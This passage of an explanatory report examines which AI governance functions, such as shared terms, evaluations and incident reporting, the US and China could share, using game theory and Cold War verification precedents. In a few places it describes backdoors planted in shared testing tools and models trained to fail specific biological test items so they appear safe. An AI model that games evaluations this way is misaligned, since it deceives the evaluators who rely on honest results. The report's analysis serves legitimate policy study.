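# International cooperation on AI safety: which governance functions can be shared between different political systems

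## How political systems differ on AI and what cooperation means

International cooperation on AI safety is work that states do together, or separately towards agreed goals, to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. A practical question is which AI governance functions states can share when their laws, courts and political aims differ. The United States and China are the main case. Their developers build most of the most capable general-purpose models, while the risks are global, as Machado (2026) notes in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

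The governance function is a more useful unit for studying cooperation than a country's whole system of AI governance. A function is one job, such as testing models or collecting incident reports, considered apart from the law that authorizes it and the agency that performs it. Nobody expects the US Congress to adopt Chinese content rules or Chinese ministries to accept American court rulings, but two laboratories can run the same test on the same model even if one works under a statute and the other under a contract with the developer. A function transfers when states with different political systems can perform it jointly or by compatible methods without adopting each other's laws.

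Five functions matter most for frontier models. Agreeing on risk terms means settling what a word such as "incident" covers and what evidence shows that a danger is real. Testing, or evaluation, measures what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Transparency means that developers disclose what they know about a model's risks and what they have done about them. Incident reporting collects accounts of events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, so that others can avoid a repeat. Early warning means that one government urgently alerts another to a danger that may spread, before all the facts are known.

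A state can share only the functions it performs at home, and many states have gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with Chinese and British co-leads, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

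States can also share a function more or less closely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination, where parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and collaboration, where they pursue shared goals jointly. Its example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed a common intention to steer AI towards beneficial use but began no joint effort to carry it out. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the US and UK AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models.

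Other writers use "coordination" and "collaboration" differently. For example, the World Internet Conference recommends "coordinated governance" that includes sharing risk evidence and response information, which this report would call collaboration. The distinction matters in practice because coordination can begin with an agreed text, while collaboration needs staff, access to models and permission to exchange data.

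Parallel action is a loose form of cooperation in which each government takes measures, such as testing or restraining AI models, for its own reasons, whether or not the other does the same. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has proposed this frame for US-China talks, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adopts it. Parallel action requires little trust because neither side makes promises that the other has to check. Without promises, it also offers little assurance, since either side can stop when its own reasons change.

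### Four differences between political systems

Whether countries can share a governance function depends on a few working rules as much as on their general forms of government. Four of these rules come up in every kind of cooperation on frontier models.

| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can compel a developer to disclose | Agencies and Congress within their remits, and some states; no general federal power over frontier models | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries, for services open to the public | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | Sector regulators within their remits |
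| Who may publish the result | Developers, private evaluators and agencies, within contracts, classification and export controls | Developers and institutes, within state limits on sensitive findings | Developers, and the Commission if it protects trade secrets | Developers, private evaluators and the AI Security Institute, within their access agreements |
| Independence of evaluators and courts | Official evaluator inside a department; independent courts | Leading evaluators with state ties; courts under Party leadership | Official evaluator inside the Commission; independent courts | Official evaluator inside a department; independent courts |
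| What counts as a state secret | Government information that officials classify | Broad statutory fields, including science and technology | Mainly a matter for each member state | Information that the state restricts for national safety or interests |

The EU is closer to China than to the US federal government in its power to compel AI providers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and places further duties on providers of models that present systemic risk (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the provider. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services to the public to explain their training data and algorithms when regulators inspect them.

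The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with five developers. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so some binding duties come from a state government with no role in foreign policy.

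The US federal government can restrict access to AI models even without a licence requirement. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, an export-control order that restricted foreign access to two of them, and Anthropic withdrew the one it had released to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the government later lifted the controls on that model. The episode shows that the government has strong power to stop a model from crossing a border but weak power to make its developer explain it.

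The right to publish matters because findings that one side cannot share are of little use to the other. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities require product makers to report a newly found flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. They also forbid passing unpublished flaws to foreign parties other than the product's maker. Both provisions could apply to a model test that finds such flaws. In the United States, the process for designating a "covered frontier model" under the June order is classified, so a foreign partner might never learn which models US officials worry about most. In the EU, officials who obtain a developer's documents must protect its trade secrets. Developers give the UK's AI Security Institute access voluntarily, which can give them influence over what it publishes.

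Independence is harder to compare, because all the official evaluators are part of government. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and the British institute to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, which enforces the Act. China's nearest equivalent is CnAISDA, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, a coalition of Chinese institutions that began work in February 2025. In the prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li writes that at least two of its members have direct government ties, and that Western researchers have practical reasons to wonder whether a Chinese co-author's position reflects independent analysis or a message from the state.

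The systems differ more in who can contradict the official evaluator. An American or British university, newspaper or testing firm can publicly dispute a government finding, and a developer can challenge the government in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel a fine that the Commission imposes under the AI Act. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and in 2017 Zhou Qiang, then the country's chief justice, publicly rejected judicial independence as an erroneous Western idea. A foreign partner who receives a Chinese test result therefore has fewer outside checks to rely on and more reason to repeat the test. Independence also doesn't give an evaluator the power to act on its findings. Machado mapped twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked that power.

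Secrecy law determines what an evaluator may hand over. US officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private developer's test results usually start out unclassified. Export controls can still bar a company from sharing technology with foreigners, even if the technology is not secret. China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, extends to science, technology and economic development. It also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would cause harm if released. These categories are so broad that a Chinese participant may find it hard to tell in advance whether a test result falls within them.

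The EU treaties make each member state responsible for its own national security, so the Commission cannot promise to share a national intelligence service's information with a foreign partner. The UK's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to disclose restricted information for the benefit of a foreign power and for a purpose that harms national safety or interests. An official exchange with China would need clear authorisation on the British side too.

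Countries do not divide consistently into democratic and authoritarian blocs on these four rules. They do on courts and public criticism, but not on compulsory disclosure. Prabhakar and colleagues compared eight jurisdictions as of August 2026 and argue against dividing them into "two simple camps". Japan's AI law relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute, and the UK leaves AI to its existing sector regulators. When the Paris AI Action Summit issued a declaration in February 2025, China signed it and the United States and the United Kingdom did not. In July 2026 the US government was still limiting Anthropic's more capable Mythos 5 model to approved US users, which excluded democratic allies as well as China.

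### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Contacts between the American and Chinese governments on AI are recent, and they have already gone through one full reversal.

- November 2023: Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in the United Kingdom. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) treats the signatures as a sign that both recognised the need for international cooperation. In the same year AI became a subject of a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping for the first time.
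- May 2024: The two governments held their first dedicated AI talks, in Geneva, where progress stalled because one side sent technical experts and the other political officials. That November Biden and Xi issued a statement on human control over nuclear weapons.
- January to September 2025: The United States turned away from multilateral AI governance. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on taking office, and the US delegation left the Paris declaration unsigned. The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, dropping "safety" from the title, to create CAISI. In September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council.
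- May 2026: Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- September 2026: During Xi's state visit to Washington the two sides agreed to hold a further round by November and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept to "AI".
- November 2026: Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the 19th. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of the technology, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

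In 2025 the US government retreated from global rule-making but kept building its own coalitions. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, after its second summit in June 2026. China has gathered 29 signatories for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it plans to base in Shanghai. Contacts among researchers also continued. Li's essay in China Focus distinguishes policy cooperation, which broke down in 2025, from the joint production of technical knowledge, which Li thinks intensified. One of Li's examples is a March 2026 workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai, where members of the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier models. When official talks resumed, officials could draw on people who already knew one another's systems.

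### Why the talks resumed

MacCarthy and Schonander place the turning point on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations harden their systems against the attacks that Mythos made possible. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. No Chinese institution was among them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

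The announcement fits the first reason Bucknall and colleagues give for cooperation between rivals, a risk that no actor can manage alone. Banks and power companies in both countries depend on widely used software, and a criminal group with a model like Mythos could attack them in either country. After the Beijing summit, Bessent said the talks were meant to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Chinese officials had a further reason for concern, since a foreign company now had a powerful tool for finding software flaws and their own institutions could not examine it.

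Mythos is probably only part of the explanation. The Beijing summit came five weeks after the announcement, but the two presidents had been meeting over trade since their October 2025 truce, so AI was added to talks that were already under way. Chinese capability had also risen. According to assessments cited by Prabhakar and colleagues, the leading Chinese systems were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models by mid-2026. If that gap holds, each dangerous capability that appears first in an American laboratory will soon exist in a Chinese one, and neither government can deal with it by monitoring only its own companies. Xi used the September visit to argue that the two countries have more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete (Guangming Online, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026).

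The same alarm also strengthened the case for controls. The export order on Anthropic's models came a month after the Beijing summit. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls and access to US models off the agenda, because a dispute over either could take over talks that are meant to be technical.

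The two governments also disagree about what the talks should lead to. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Kratsios had ruled this out a month earlier, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The American position excludes a common regulator, but a shared test method or an agreed incident report form can fit both positions, provided that neither government has to present it as a step towards the other's goal.

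## Deciding whether a governance function can be shared

A negotiator can screen any proposal to share a governance function by asking two questions. The first is whether taking part could give the other side something valuable or dangerous. The second is whether a side that keeps its word would still benefit if the other does not. The two governments do not need to trust each other to answer either question.

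The screening works best on one narrow proposal at a time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists several kinds of AI cooperation, from developing safety techniques to preventing severe misuse, and treats them as largely independent. A government that rejects one can still accept the others. In practice the screening has four steps:

1. Write down exactly what each side would give and receive, such as a text, test results, access to a model or visits by staff.
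2. Check each item for what it exposes.
3. Work out what each side gains or loses if the other shirks.
4. If the proposal fails, remove the part that made it fail and screen it again.

### What joining exposes

Bucknall and colleagues, writing in April 2025, describe four risks of working with a rival on technical AI safety:

- Advancing capabilities everywhere. Some safety research also makes AI systems perform better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the standard example.
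- Helping a rival in particular. A country that leads in AI may narrow its own lead by giving a partner knowledge or resources.
- Revealing sensitive information. A joint study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure may require details of that infrastructure.
- Giving a hostile partner an opening. The partner could plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control, in software that both sides build, or misuse resources that the other side lends.

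They rate four areas of work against these risks. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including safety frameworks and incident-reporting rules. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software, and evaluations are methods for testing models.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival in particular | Reveals sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
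|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols score lowest on risk because they record what all parties already know, and no party needs access to another's systems. The remaining risk is political, because states and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests. The paper describes Chinese companies promoting standards in an international body, and China then enforcing those standards on foreign companies within its borders. It describes such misuse as the exception.

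Verification research carries almost as little risk. The two sides can restrict a check to claims that both already know about, so a rival learns little from it. Developing the verification tools is riskier. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security systems, and a partner that helps build a tool could insert a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

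Shared infrastructure is risky because it has many uses. A computing cluster for safety experiments could also train a dangerous system, although partners sharing the cluster would be more likely to notice. Testing software carries less risk. Two such packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, probably reveal nothing sensitive about the countries that built them.

Evaluations can be risky to share because a good test draws the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing so can also improve the product. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, which made the instruction useful to developers as well as testers. Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks also contain specialist knowledge, while tests for false or biased answers mostly do not.

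Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols suit cooperation between rivals best, but they do not rule out the other two areas. Their ratings are expert judgements based on examples and argument, not on a scoring procedure or a count of past harms. They do not claim that their list of four risks is complete, and they leave out benefits, so a low risk rating shows only that an activity is comparatively safe, not whether it is worth doing.

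A Chinese panel might also give different ratings. All 22 authors list affiliations in Europe or North America, and Chinese experts might worry more about verification devices built into American chips. The paper also appeared a year before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which made knowledge of how to test a model's hacking skills more sensitive. The broad categories are a reasonable starting point, but a negotiator has to repeat the assessment for the exact items to be exchanged.

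### Whether the function still pays if the other side shirks

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, is a simple way to examine shirking. A payoff table lists what each side gets under every combination of choices. The numbers in the two tables below are illustrative. In each cell, the United States' payoff comes first and China's second, and higher numbers are better.

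Agreeing on common risk terms is a coordination game, in which each side does best by matching the other.

| Illustrative payoffs: common terms | China uses common terms | China keeps its own terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States uses common terms | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| United States keeps its own terms | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China uses the common terms, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by using them too and 1 by refusing. Neither side gains by cheating. A government that goes first risks only rewriting its documents for nothing, and the two governments can avoid that risk by adopting the terms on the same day.

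The main difficulty in setting a shared standard is agreeing on whose terms to adopt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classes standard-setting partly as a "Battle of the Sexes", a game in which both players want to agree but each prefers a different agreement. Bargaining over the wording can take years, but once the sides agree, each has its own reasons to keep using the standard.

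A mutual limit on AI development is different. The same work treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

| Illustrative payoffs: limit on development | China keeps the limit | China secretly advances |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States secretly advances | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

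The United States gets a higher payoff by advancing than by complying, whether China keeps the limit (5 rather than 3) or cheats (1 rather than 0). China faces the same choice, so both advance and receive 1 each, although both would have received 3 by complying. In one *GT-HarmBench* scenario, the player is a defence minister negotiating over autonomous strike drones. The minister's worst outcome is to honour a limit while the rival secretly builds swarms of drones.

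Governments are tempted to cheat because they value being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) writes a country's security as *U* = *m*₁ − *ψm*₂, where *m*₁ is its own AI capability, *m*₂ is its rival's, and *ψ* is a positive number for how much the rival's capability reduces the country's security. A country that pauses alone to improve safety loses security by this measure if its rival keeps going.

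The formula leaves out the danger that the technology poses to the country that builds it. If US officials believed that racing ahead alone could end in a disaster at home, their payoff for cheating might fall from 5 to below 3. If Chinese officials believed the same, the limit would become a coordination game too. Conversely, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that when governments think the risks are fairly low, each may have reason to race. An agreed assessment of the evidence could therefore matter even to governments that will not accept a limit.

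Repeated dealings give both sides a reason to keep a limit even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose the two governments make the same choice every year, and each abandons the limit for good once the other cheats. A government that cheats gets 5 points instead of 3 in the first year, and 1 instead of 3 in every later year. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a point received next year. The later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today, which equals or exceeds the first-year gain of 2 when *d* is at least ½. A government that expects the talks to collapse will value future rounds less, so the reversal of US policy in 2025 makes this condition harder to meet.

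The calculation assumes that each side notices cheating within a year, so it depends on verification. Let *p* be the chance that the other side detects a secret advance early enough to respond, leaving the cheater with 1 point instead of 5. Cheating is then worth 5 − 4*p* points on average. If *p* exceeds ½, this is less than the 3 points for complying, even if the governments never deal with each other again. Early detection also protects the honest side, because it can resume development and get 1 point rather than 0.

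Detection has to come in time to be useful. If monitoring works almost in real time, a cheater would have to complete a decisive move perhaps within hours, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Slower monitoring gives the cheater more time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a follower that secretly restarts would catch up. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later.

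In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Halving monitoring costs extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling them rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and a scenario of very fast AI progress, so they are better evidence that monitoring costs matter than of how long a real pause would last. Even with monitoring, mutual racing remains a stable outcome in the model. Verification makes a limit possible, but governments still have to choose it. Whether they should negotiate one is disputed.

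Many proposals fall between the two tables, and changing their content can move them from one to the other. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that several dangerous uses of AI also have military or intelligence value, including finding unknown software flaws to attack. Neither government is likely to give up its ability to find such flaws. Both might willingly exchange warnings about flaws that criminals already exploit, but would be tempted to hold back any that their own intelligence services could use.

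### What Cold War rivals shared and withheld

American and Soviet officials faced the same two questions about nuclear weapons. In three cases they found something useful to share and kept the rest secret.

The simplest case involved Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Shirking also posed little problem, because the United States lost little if Soviet engineers ignored the designs and faced a lower risk of accidental war if they used them.

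The US government did not give every country the same help. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the success with the Soviet Union partly to earlier contacts between the two sides, and finds that a lack of such contacts hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 exposed much more. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not ratified it, because of doubts about measuring explosions from a distance and Soviet reluctance to admit inspectors. Soviet officials wanted to rely on seismometers far from the test site. US officials believed this method could be wrong by as much as 100% and preferred one called CORRTEX, in which technicians run a cable down a hole a few yards from the bomb. The blast destroys the cable from the bottom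 up, and technicians calculate the strength of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens.

The two governments decided to try both methods. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, the December 1987 agreement in effect authorised either one. Each country then set off an explosion at its own test site while scientists from the other measured it. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Central Asia on 14 September.

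The scientists exchanged a great deal of information about their tests but kept the design of the bombs secret. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, each side gave the other the size, location and geology of five past tests, along with rock cores from its test area, so that the other could check its instruments against known explosions. Both also shared their measurements of the new explosions. A 105-page agreement set the rules, guards fenced off the cables leading to the device, and each side could search the other's belongings. Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and soil and rock samples in crates that three Americans had packed. The State Department kept the three from returning, and the experiment went ahead.

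After the second explosion, the White House called CORRTEX, the US government's preferred method, effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The final arrangement did not depend on Moscow accepting that judgment, because the treaty's 1990 protocol (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) provides for both methods. A country preparing for a CORRTEX-type measurement must describe the rock and supply drawings of the explosive canister's external dimensions at least 120 days ahead, but it keeps exclusive control over the test.

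Ratification followed in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says the steps the scientists developed jointly made it possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the measurement procedures. Calibration is the most useful part of this precedent for AI. Two laboratories can compare their methods on a model whose behaviour both already know, then use those methods on other models without revealing how those models were built.

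The Open Skies Treaty made exposure routine by allowing members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, using certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight, and its representatives flew on board. The Russian Foreign Ministry also describes inspections of the sensor covers, to check that nobody had used the sensors in transit, and of the image-processing software. The observed country received a copy of all the data, and any other member could buy it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*.

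Members of the Open Skies Treaty had flown 1,500 missions by October 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The United States withdrew in November 2020, citing concerns about Russian compliance. Many of its allies remained members and could still obtain data from flights over Russia. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russia asked the remaining members to commit not to pass this data to the United States. Russia left the treaty in December 2021.

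Controls on the aircraft could not solve this problem, because the dispute was about who would see the pictures after the flight. An exchange of AI test results or incident reports faces the same problem, particularly when one party has close allies in the arrangement. The terms of the exchange should state who may receive the information and what happens to it if a party leaves.

### The objection that safety help strengthens a rival

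Some safety help may increase danger by making a rival more willing to use AI. RAND compares such help to "seatbelts and brakes" that could let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". It reasons that governments avoid relying on unreliable systems for important tasks. If American help makes those systems more controllable, Chinese agencies may use them in weapons, power grids and other critical roles. China could then become a stronger military competitor, and the systems might still be unreliable enough to start a crisis or cause an accident that crosses borders.

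US officials had the same concern about Permissive Action Links. They feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at a higher state of readiness and so increase the overall risk.

Safety research can also improve capabilities directly. Developers can use a test of a model's hacking skill to help train that skill. RAND adds that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs help developers who lack advanced chips, including Chinese companies under US export controls, but don't make models safer.

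The usual reply is that Chinese researchers are highly skilled and will discover most of the same techniques anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. The leading Chinese systems are only months behind, so withholding a technique may delay them only briefly, though a short delay matters more when progress is fast.

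A better reply is that the objection depends on whether unreliability is what keeps the rival from using AI. If Chinese agencies avoid using AI in a dangerous role because it is unreliable, making it more reliable could increase the total risk, but if they would use it anyway, the same help makes an accident less likely. China already deploys advanced AI widely, so the objection is weak for systems like public chatbots. It is much stronger for military systems, where outsiders can rarely see what is in use and neither side could easily check a promise to restrict safety techniques to civilian models.

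The objection therefore applies more to some functions than to others. A method for making models follow orders more reliably could be just as useful in a weapon, whereas an agreed definition of an AI incident has almost no effect on what a model can do. For this reason, RAND recommends concentrating on nontechnical topics such as risk management and incident reporting, but warns that some of these could also encourage riskier use.

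### An easy case: a shared incident form

A shared incident form would record what happened, what kind of AI system was involved, how serious the harm was and what stopped it. Companies or agencies in both countries could fill it in under their own country's laws. The two sides would first have to agree on compatible definitions of an incident.

The blank form exposes almost nothing, because it contains no secrets and requires no access to the other side's systems. It collects knowledge that both sides already have, so it does not advance anyone's AI or give a rival any particular advantage. A partner could press for categories that make its own companies look good, but the other side would see this in the draft.

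The form would also be useful to one side if the other neglected it. If the United States adopted it and Chinese agencies rarely used it, American agencies would still have consistent records of their own incidents, and the United States would lose only the effort of negotiating. It might also learn from the talks. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some kind of incident reporting, which gave Chinese officials practical experience that their American counterparts lacked.

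Exchanging completed forms is a separate proposal that needs its own screening. Bucknall and colleagues observe that existing incident databases rely on news articles, and that non-public information may be crucial for estimating risk. But a detailed report could reveal weaknesses in a hospital's network or a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards. China's restrictions on sharing details of unpublished software flaws abroad could prevent its companies from sending some reports. If one side sent full reports and the other sent only trivial ones, the honest side would give away information and get nothing useful back.

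The two governments can reduce this risk by starting with the form and a small exchange of closed cases, with technical details removed. They could add more sensitive fields later if both sides contribute reports of similar quality.

### A hard case: shared test items for biological weapons risk

Test items for biological weapons risk are questions or tasks that show whether a model could help someone produce or spread a dangerous pathogen. Both governments have reason to share them, because they want to keep such weapons away from terrorists and because laboratories that use the same items can compare their results directly.

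All four risks are serious here. A developer anywhere who wanted a model with dangerous capabilities could use its scores on the test items to guide training. The items could help a rival in particular if they came with techniques for getting a model's best performance. The answers would contain specialist knowledge, and even the choice of questions could reveal which steps in making a weapon government experts consider hardest. A hostile partner could also train its model to fail or refuse these particular items, so that it looked safe in the test but remained dangerous on similar tasks.

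Bucknall and colleagues rate the risk of revealing sensitive information as moderate for evaluations as a whole. They warn specifically about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tests, so a set of real biological test questions with answers should be rated as riskier than evaluations in general.

The risk of shirking further weakens the case for the proposal. If the other side passes the items to its weapons scientists or leaks them, ending the exchange will not undo the disclosure. Repeated dealings deter cheating when the victim can respond before suffering too much damage, but here a single disclosure may do all the damage. Verification is also of limited help, because it is very hard to check that nobody has copied a document.

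The full proposal therefore fails, but parts of it can pass. The two sides could agree on how to write test items, how many to use, how to score the answers and how to report uncertainty. Each would then write its own biological items and keep them secret. To check whether they score consistently, both could first grade the same answers to harmless chemistry or biology questions. Their results would be less comparable than if they used a common set of items, but neither side would have to hand over knowledge about weapons.

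A technical alternative is a secure testing environment, which runs one side's test questions on the other side's model while keeping the questions private. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations. Before using such an environment to test for biological risk, each government would need to be confident that the other had not built a backdoor into it. The two sides could start by developing the environment openly and trying it on harmless questions.

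## Finding counterparts and choosing a forum

A proposal that passes both screening questions still needs an office on each side to carry it out. A useful counterpart has matching expertise and enough authority to act on what it agrees to. For frontier models, neither Washington nor Beijing has a single body with both. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as an expertise-authority gap between the people who can evaluate models and those with the power to decide what happens to them.

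If American and Chinese testers agree that a certain score shows a model can attack a power grid, their agreement has no effect until someone more senior adopts it, because neither team can keep such a model off the market. A US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier could agree to hold back dangerous models, but neither could tell which models are dangerous or notice if the other side had left one out.

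Asia Society argues that the gap explains why talks can fail even when both leaders want them to succeed, though it does not claim that the gap matters more than mistrust or rivalry. Its evidence is limited to how the two bureaucracies are organized and one failed dialogue. However, Machado finds that almost all evaluation bodies in twenty other jurisdictions lack power to act, which suggests that the problem is common.

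### Who does what in Washington

A working dialogue on frontier models needs technical evaluation, security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorization. The table shows the role of five American agencies in each, based mainly on Asia Society's description. A dash means no significant role.

| | Technical evaluation | Security review | Industrial policy | Diplomacy | Political authorization |
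|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Most experienced government tester of frontier models | Supports classified cyber tests | Advises within the Commerce Department | – | – |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Cyber and AI expertise | Strongest agency on cyber threats | – | – | – |
| Energy Department | Classified tests for nuclear and radiological risk | Weapons proliferation | – | – | – |
| Treasury | – | Risks to the financial system | Trade and economic security | Leads the AI talks with China | Its secretary has the president's backing |
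| State Department | – | Escalation and strategic stability | AI supply chains | Arms control and foreign relations | – |

CAISI is the obvious partner for technical talks, but it is vulnerable to domestic politics. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented an executive order issued that month. If a Chinese laboratory had arranged a joint test with CAISI in March, it would have been dealing with a new director by May and been unsure by the end of June whether the result could be published.

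The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has far more weight inside the government. Asia Society expects it to insist on a major say in how and when developers release powerful models. But it is a poor choice for early meetings with Chinese officials because it is an intelligence agency that also works on cyberattacks.

The Energy Department is easier to overlook, but its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have been testing Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether the models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. Asia Society thinks these weapons may be the easiest early subject for a technical exchange, since neither government wants others to acquire them. The exchange would have to cover testing methods rather than test items, for the same reasons that biological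 test items can't be shared.

The Treasury has a leading role because President Trump put Scott Bessent in charge of trade negotiations with China, and the AI dialogue grew out of those. The department has little history with AI, and Bessent's small staff has to coordinate many agencies that want to take part. The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability would suit talks about military AI, but it would be less suited to talks about testing and releasing commercial models, because so much private business depends on their outcome.

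Two White House offices make it harder to identify the right US counterpart. The Office of the National Cyber Director has tried to become the lead agency on frontier models, although its main work is defending networks. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios, helped write the administration's AI Action Plan and has concentrated on promoting AI.

### Who does what in Beijing

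China's agencies have a different gap, as the same five needs show.

| | Technical evaluation | Security review | Industrial policy | Diplomacy | Political authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Requires assessments, with help from technical bodies | Content, data and algorithms | – | – | Clears AI services for public release |
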